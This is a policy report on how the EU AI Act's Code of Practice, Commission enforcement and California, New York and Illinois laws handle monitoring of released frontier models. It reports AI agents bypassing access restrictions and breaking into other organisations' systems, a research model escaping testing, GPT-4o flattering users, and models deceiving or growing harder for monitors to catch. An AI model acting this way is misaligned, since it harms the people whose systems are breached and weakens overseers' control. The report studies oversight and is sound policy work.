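To make the rules on external evaluators more precise, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring their qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the feedback was positive but included some concerns. A scoring system would help regulators assess the evaluators, but it would not help them determine how often testing should happen.

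### Model reports and who is responsible

Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold. This list is probably the best place in the Code for a behavioural limit. A developer could write that the risk is acceptable as long as the model helps with fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous requests, which would give the developer a good reason to keep measuring that rate.

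Measure 7.6, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. Examples include a material change in the model's propensities and a near miss, which is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. This requirement is firmer than Google DeepMind's framework, under which monitoring "may" lead to an update.

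Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The exception for unchanged models is a little odd, because a developer would need to measure the model's propensities to know that it applies, and one that hadn't measured them could sincerely believe that nothing had changed.

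Signatories base each update on a full risk assessment, but they can reuse any parts of an earlier one that are still appropriate. They must send the updated report within five business days of approving it.

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for managing risk into oversight, ownership, "support and monitoring", and assurance. "Monitoring" here means checking the company's risk management rather than watching the model. A signatory can meet this requirement by giving the job to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or product development. That separation could have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI gave users' ratings more weight than its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. The people in charge must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

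The European Commission's separate study of this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), focuses on the division of responsibilities, because "the need for clarification is greatest here", and includes a detailed checklist. Measure 3.5 could also use a checklist.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

Commitment 9 has the most precise deadlines in the chapter. They apply when a model's direct or indirect involvement has led to one of the harms below, or when the developer suspects with reasonable likelihood that it has.

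| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the developer is doing about it. An analysis of the causes can come later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. It must keep its records for at least five years.

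All four deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In the Medicare case, a five-day deadline would have expired by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency, but it wouldn't have made OpenAI find the incident sooner. The Code requires developers to send these reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, so the organisation whose system an agent broke into might still have to wait to learn of the breach.

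Samwald and colleagues do try to make discovery more likely. Signatories must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and must tell users and other companies how to report one. The drafters also point out that important information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident, so developers need to keep track of it beforehand. That is sensible, but there is no deadline for finding an incident, and a developer with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report. (The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.)

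### What happens if a bad behaviour becomes twice as common

Suppose a signatory sends the AI Office a report on its best agent model on 1 February, when the agent bypasses an access restriction in one of every 10,000 sessions. By the end of March, it does so in two of every 10,000. At a million sessions a day, that is an increase from 100 cases a day to 200.

The company first has to notice the change. By the sample-size formula given earlier, it would need to grade about 235,000 sessions from each period to have a good chance of doing so. The Code requires "appropriate" monitoring, which leaves the company to decide whether to grade that many sessions or to rely on feedback and incident forms. Customers may well not complain, because the agent is finishing their tasks.

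If the company notices the change on, say, 1 April, it has to decide whether the change materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. If its February report set a limit of 1.5 cases per 10,000 sessions, the new rate of about 2 per 10,000 clearly exceeds it. If the report only required the safeguards to "remain effective", staff could argue that they still are, because 99.98% of sessions are fine.

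If they decide the change is material, the company must carry out a full risk assessment and update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the company might finish around the end of April and send the report in early May. In some cases, the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it gets an interim report straight away.

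The timetable is stricter if the company caused the change deliberately, for example by retraining the model, because it must then finish the assessment and the new report before releasing the change. But this presumably helps only if the company could foresee the effect. If the retraining was meant to make the agent faster and nobody expected it to bypass more restrictions, the company would notice the problem only after release.

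The company must then decide whether the risk is still acceptable. It sets its own criteria, which must include measurable capability levels for the main risks, but propensities are optional, so an agent that misbehaves twice as often but is no more capable could stay at the same level. The company can't ignore the change entirely, because it must still allow a safety margin for safeguards that fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model "as necessary", add safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead.

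If staff instead decide in April that the change isn't material, the next regular report is due by 1 August, four months after the rate doubled. That report should describe the model's propensities, but the Code doesn't require a monthly rate, so the AI Office might see the new figure without learning when the rate changed.

None of this counts as a serious incident unless someone is harmed in one of the ways listed in the table. If one of the sessions led to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company would have five days to report it after learning that its model was involved. The other 199 cases that day might be near misses at most, which have no reporting deadline of their own.

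### Whether the Code requires continuous behavioural measurement

The Code requires signatories to monitor a model throughout its life, but lets them choose what to measure, how often and how precisely.

The Code sets fairly demanding statistical standards for the evaluations in a full risk assessment. Its glossary mentions large enough samples, statistical power and repeated runs as ways to show that a test result is sound. But the Code explicitly exempts the lighter tests between assessments from these standards, so a developer could run careful tests twice a year and rough ones in between, and never produce a rate that anyone could compare from month to month.

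The Code could be read more strictly. Monitoring has to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, and signatories agree to interpret everything in light of that purpose. If a company's case for safety depends on its model refusing 99% of dangerous requests, appropriate monitoring would arguably have to check that figure periodically. Signatories also recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art. OpenAI has shown that it can measure twenty kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic, so the AI Office could argue that such measurement is now the state of the art for a company with the necessary logs.

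This argument is reasonable but would be hard to win. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier risks, which makes it hard to prove that any one method is the state of the art. The statement about adopting the state of the art is also in the chapter's introductory recitals rather than in a commitment. Even if a developer had to check its refusal rate periodically, it might only have to do so every six months.

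The Code permits continuous behavioural measurement, and the AI Office has begun to encourage something like it. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the Office presented how analysing people's use of a released model can support monitoring. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that this included information on how models behave in real applications.

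### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

- The developers whose frameworks METR compared include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

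The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models in the systemic-risk category. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has published an account of how its practices align with the Code.

The list of signatories used to be longer. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 in the first group, and *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 in February. The Commission does not explain the drop, but notes that some names may not appear immediately.

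xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it considers the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, as Outlook Business reports. For monitoring, this makes no difference, because xAI has accepted everything described above. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

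Meta refused to sign any part of the code on 18 July 2025, arguing that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, Euronews reported. It still has to obey Article 55 of the AI Act. The Commission has told companies that don't sign to expect stricter controls, according to *AI Act*, an article by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu aren't on the Commission's list of signatories either.

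### Too vague or too burdensome

Critics can fairly object that much of the chapter cannot be verified. In the example above, the outcome depends on what is "appropriate", what is "material" and how long is "reasonable", and the company makes the first judgement each time. The public can check even less than the AI Office, since signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

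The drafters would probably reply that fixed rules go out of date quickly. Regulators might learn very little about an agent released in late 2026 from a test that was useful in July 2025. The AI Office can also ask for a developer's reasons, test results and records of key decisions, so it may not accept a weak justification. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

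But flexible rules need skilled people to enforce them. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, for regular reviews of the text (for example, every two years), and for continuing guidance on how to comply.

Meta objects that the Code requires too much. A full assessment takes weeks and normally involves outside evaluators, and the developer may have to repeat it every six months. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Many of those would be well behind the most capable models by then. The Code eases some requirements for smaller companies and for models that are no more dangerous than one already assessed.

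The complaint is reasonable for full assessments, but not for measuring behaviour, which costs little by the earlier estimates. The two problems also make each other worse. Because a "material" change triggers weeks of work, a company has a reason to decide that a change isn't material, and the vague wording makes that decision hard to challenge. A short monthly table of rates for a few agreed behaviours would take far less work than a new Model Report and be much easier for the AI Office to check.

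## How the European Commission has enforced the rules since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make developers of general-purpose models answer questions, open their models to testing and fix problems. So far it has only asked questions, some about how companies monitor models on the market and others about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. As of 4 December, the Commission had not found that either company broke the AI Act.

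### From voluntary access to legal powers

The Act's duties for the most capable models had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, relied on informal talks and the companies' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

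On 31 July, a day after Anthropic disclosed its intrusions, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already in talks with both companies, which had briefed it on the incidents. Because the officials were responding to a series of hacks, their remark is little evidence that the Commission expects companies to measure a model's ordinary behaviour.

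The enforcement powers took effect two days later. They cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the Commission didn't plan to use them straight away. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) calls the informal talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. This is a sensible way to start with new and fairly vague rules, because officials can correct a company's misreading without fining it. The drawback is that the public can't see what the companies agreed to change.

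### What a provider risks at each step

The Commission's main powers are in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, and Article 101 covers fines.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What the provider risks |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and any other information needed to show compliance | A fine for ignoring the request or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
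| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | A fine for obstructing the evaluation |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Losing EU customers, and a fine for not complying |
| Proceedings and fine (Article 101) | Open a case, send preliminary findings and impose a fine | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

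Under the maximum fines given in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, the same limit applies to a company that ignores a request for information, so a company with something serious to hide would not lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer. The actual amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

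A request for information could be enough to find out whether a company measures its model's behaviour. The Commission could ask how often an agent bypassed access restrictions in each of the past twelve weeks, how many sessions the company graded and how accurate the grader was. If the company had never counted the bypasses, it would have to say so or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out how the Commission's evaluations will work. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights and hosting infrastructure. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity. This helps with repeated tests, because a provider that saw the prompts could train its model to pass. With this access, the Commission could run a fixed probe set on a released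 model every week, though it would still need the provider's data on real use.

Measures under Article 93 could go further. A provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding, and the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider doesn't keep them. For example, a developer might promise to test its safeguards every week and report any large drop in their effectiveness within five days. Such commitments would set specific frequencies and deadlines for the "appropriate" monitoring in the Code of Practice, at least for that company.

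Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to open proceedings, send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It can open proceedings without having found a breach or evaluated the model, so it could go straight from asking questions to opening a case. It must close the case if it finds no grounds for a fine.

The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests.

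### The first requests, in August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers and so is well placed to know, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

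A Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests, according to Borak (2026). Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки* reports that several Chinese companies were among them. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Only providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

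Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect a model from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after its public release.

She has described the monitoring question in slightly different ways. In Dublin on 14 October she again spoke of "monitoring how models are used", but in Lisbon in November she said the Commission had asked how companies monitor the model itself after it reaches the market. A company could answer the Dublin version just by describing its misuse filters. The Commission hasn't published the requests, so it isn't clear which question the companies had to answer, or whether they had to give any measured rates.

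The requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company that didn't reply wouldn't necessarily be fined at once. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies have a legal right to complain that the model's provider has broken the rules. Suppose a hospital software firm sends the same 2,000 questions to a model every Monday and finds that unsafe answers have risen from 1% to 4%. It could send the figures to the AI Office even if the provider hadn't noticed the change.

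### Questions about the incidents

On 9 October Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act's enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, they discussed models escaping human control, how well models can be monitored, and AI systems that improve themselves. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

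Reports that day named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. The Commission had not named them before. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen warns that competition could push companies to release products they haven't tested enough, and argues a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Like the company frameworks, her remarks are mostly about the decision to release.

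Some reports called the requests an investigation, although the Commission hadn't opened formal proceedings. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily but the AI Office found them insufficient.

Sources disagree about when the Commission asked specifically about the incidents. Bloomberg places the questions in October, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had sent them "last Friday", which was 6 November. Her date is more reliable for the detailed follow-up. The Commission may have sent an earlier request in October, or Bloomberg's sources may have meant the month when the companies' names became public. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages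 des agents* (2026) reports two requests to each company, which would fit one in August and one in November, but this small technology site is weak evidence on the point.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She told ECO that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

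Her remark fits what the companies have disclosed. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the Medicare intrusion, and Google learned of its incidents from a testing firm. To find out how many incidents there were, the Commission also has to ask how thoroughly each company searched. A count of three incidents is much more informative if the company adds that they occurred in 141,006 runs, all of which were reviewed.

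The Commission also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of an article in the news outlet Rapporteur. This is the most relevant of the publicly known questions to monitoring after release. A full answer would include, for each model, the share of known bad sessions that the company's monitors catch. OpenAI left those figures out of its public account in October, so the Commission may soon know more about this than the public does, if it asked precisely enough.

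KultureGeek reports that the Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The proceedings could also increase tensions between the EU and the US, according to Bloomberg. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

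### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and the AI Act contains exemptions for research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts therefore argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market. The dispute is only about when providers' duties begin, since the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that providers must address.

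A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. But the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In support of this view, KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development.

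The official's argument has practical appeal. A break-in by an agent does a company the same damage whether the agent was a product or an experiment, and exempting all experimental models would leave the riskiest versions, those with their safeguards removed, outside the law. But it is a stretch to treat a break-in as putting a model on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

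The risk-assessment argument has better support in the text, since Article 55 mentions development. Critics can reply that the article binds providers of models on the market, so it covers the development of models that a company goes on to sell, but not every experiment. The two arguments also seem to conflict, because if the rules don't apply during testing, it is hard to see how a company could have broken them by preparing badly for a test. The Commission would probably do better to argue that a provider's duty to manage risk also covers its research, and that the escape is evidence the provider failed in that duty. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

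The dispute matters less for released models, because both sides agree that the Act covers them. Even if the critics are right, the Commission could bring a case over poor monitoring of a model on the market. But it would need different evidence, since the incidents provide little information about how well OpenAI or Anthropic monitors the models its customers use. A case limited to the break-ins could end in a large fine without establishing how companies must monitor released models.

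### Proposals for checking the companies' answers

So far the Commission has had to rely largely on what companies tell it. In November several organisations, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

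Verifying a measured rate is easier than producing one. Suppose a company tells the Commission that its model gives dangerous help in 0.1% of responses to one kind of request. If that's right, independent graders who check 3,000 randomly chosen responses should find about three dangerous ones. If they find ten, the company's figure is almost certainly too low, because chance alone would produce ten or more in only about one check in 900. The graders would have to choose the sample themselves, and a check of this size wouldn't expose a small error, but a company that greatly understated its rate would risk being caught.

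The AI Office has a small staff for this work. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the Code's strictest chapter applies to 15 companies, the office has fewer than three safety staff for each. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help with evaluations, but it must exclude those whose ties to a provider compromise their independence, which may rule out some of the most experienced testers.

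Martino Lena (2026) mentions in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier companies. A team on site could see how staff respond to alerts and whether a monitor still works after an update, which a written answer three months later might not reveal. The evaluation rules already allow the Commission to request employee-level access, but only for a particular evaluation. A permanent team would be much more intrusive, and the companies would probably contest it. It would also need staff the AI Office doesn't yet have.

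Martino Lena argues that access isn't enough, because companies still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She proposes that the AI Office run a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Companies would have to record what they decided at each point and why. One of her examples is OpenAI's choice to count Astra's refusals as successes in tests of dangerous abilities. This is a cautious way to measure what a model can do, but outsiders need to know about it to interpret the scores.

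For monitoring, such a list could require each company to state which behaviours it counts after release, how often it counts them, and what rate would make it act. A company that counts nothing would have to say so in writing. The list wouldn't prove that a company's numbers were right, but it would let the AI Office compare companies' choices, and it would need far fewer staff than a team in every company.

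## US state laws: published frameworks, incident reports and audits

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large AI developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report their most serious incidents. Only California's is in force so far. None requires a developer to measure how a released model behaves. The time limits for reporting an incident start only when the developer learns of it, so a company that monitors less will usually have fewer incidents to report.

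### What California requires after release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security and the risks of internal use. Monitoring released models isn't a separate topic, and the closest one is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards, but only as part of deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

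The developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The yearly review covers only the document, so a developer could complete it without testing any released model.

The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. Each developer's framework explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. If it counts only gains in ability, it won't have to publish a report for an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025. A change to a model's instructions, like Grok's that July, arguably doesn't modify the model at all.

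The most frequent duty concerns developers' internal use of their own models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The law has no equivalent duty for models that customers use. This makes some sense, because outsiders can test a released model, even if they can't see users' real conversations with it.

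### What counts as an incident

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

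A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

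The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

This standard is hard to meet. Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as deception. The exception for tests might not protect OpenAI, because the company was testing its agents' hacking skills, not trying to make them deceive it. But the state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

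Under this definition, GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's praise of Hitler wouldn't qualify as reportable incidents, and neither would an agent that started bypassing access restrictions twice as often. The California Legislature states in its findings that "incident reporting systems enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence", but the reports will cover very few of those impacts.

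### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of California's text, including the four kinds of incident. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

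The table compares California's law with the amended New York act (the State Senate's *S. 8828*) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them | Describes how it "approaches" them |
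| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
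| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's most promising provision gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could, for example, require developers to publish a monthly refusal rate for each released model. The act doesn't limit the office to the examples it lists, such as sending frameworks to the office, though developers might object that those examples are more modest. Large developers must pay the costs of administering the act, which should make it easier to hire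 staff.

The Illinois audit could check whether a developer monitors its models as promised. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, and can't have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. It must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departures from the requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

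How much an auditor can find will depend on how specific the company's framework is. If a company promises to run a monitor on every agent session, the auditor can compare the monitor's logs with the number of sessions and find, for example, that it skipped 30% of them. The auditor has much less to check if the company promises only "appropriate" monitoring. The audit covers only the part of the act on frameworks, transparency and truthful statements. Incident reporting is in a separate part, so an auditor could examine how the company promised to identify incidents without having to check whether it reported them on time.

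California has since passed two laws on auditors, both signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and the agency has to consider how well they can assess systems "in operation", so their work could include models already in use. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. A developer might still do so, because a court can treat an audit to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from its model.

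AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that only registered auditors will then be able to sell the audits the law covers, and that they can't negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing. The two laws could make audits more trustworthy, but California still doesn't require frontier developers to be audited.

### Whether the laws reward not looking

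Suppose that models at each of two companies deceive their monitors ten times in a year, and every case is serious enough to be reportable. One company detects nine cases and has to file nine reports, while the other detects one and files one. Both meet their deadlines. On California's report form, companies give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. They aren't asked how many sessions they monitored, so officials could easily conclude that the company that filed one report was safer. The public would learn even less, because the state's yearly report will combine incidents from all companies without naming them.

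The wording of the deadlines affects how serious this problem is. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company that noticed strange network traffic in June but decided only in August that it was a critical safety incident might argue that the 15 days started in August. This argument is much harder to make in New York and Illinois, where the 72 hours can start as soon as a company has facts that support a reasonable belief. But the company must still have learned those facts, and none of the three laws counts from the date when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed.

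The Hugging Face case shows how the deadlines differ, assuming it was reportable and all three laws had been in force. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August in California and by 23 July in New York and Illinois. Officials in those two states could have argued for an earlier deadline, because OpenAI staff had seen agents using unauthorised channels in May. None of these deadlines would have helped if Hugging Face had missed the attack and OpenAI had not looked for it.

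The EU's incident deadlines have the same weakness, but the Code of Practice requires signatories to monitor their models and look for incidents. The state laws only require developers to describe how they identify incidents.

Companies have other reasons to monitor their models. An agent that breaks into another company's systems can harm its developer too, and the victim may discover the break-in first. There is no public evidence that any company has cut its monitoring because of these laws, and OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring while SB 53 was in force. The realistic concern is that the laws do little to make a reluctant company monitor its models.

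Whistleblower protection is a partial remedy. In California and Illinois, staff who manage the risk of critical incidents can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and report to the company's directors every quarter. California's SB 53 already requires this channel, although *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) presents it as an improvement on California's law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that California also lets employees sue over retaliation themselves and recover their legal fees.

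This protection would help an engineer whose manager hid a known incident. It would help less if the manager had refused to pay for a monitor, because a lack of monitoring isn't a violation unless the developer promised it in its framework, and employees can't report incidents that none of them has seen.

The ban on false statements may do more to encourage measurement. Developers can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that says its safeguards still block nearly all dangerous requests, but hasn't tested them since release, would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. It therefore has a reason to test first, though it could also avoid the legal risk by not making the claim.

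### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before these laws, a company that broke a promise in its framework mainly risked criticism. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a framework promises that staff will send 3,000 dangerous requests to the released model every Monday, and they skip the test for a month. The attorney general only has to compare the promise with the test records, which is far easier than proving that the company was careless in general.

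The same rule gives lawyers a reason to delete the sentence about Mondays. A company that promises to "monitor as appropriate" can run the same test every week, but if it stops, a violation is much harder to prove. A company that makes precise commitments therefore takes on more legal risk than a vaguer competitor, which takes on very little. Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones, as Anthropic does with its compliance framework for California.

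The laws limit this in a few ways. A company breaks the law if its framework leaves out any of the ten topics, and it must publish its reasons if it weakens the framework. New York's requirement to describe everything "in detail" should make it harder for companies to rely on phrases like "as appropriate", though a court or the new office will have to decide how much detail is enough.

The penalties may be too small to deter many violations. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.002% for one a hundred times bigger. The EU can fine developers up to 3%. SB 53 also doesn't specify how to count violations, so a year of skipped weekly tests could count as one violation or 52. New York's original act set higher penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New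 York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The amendment cut both figures by 90%.

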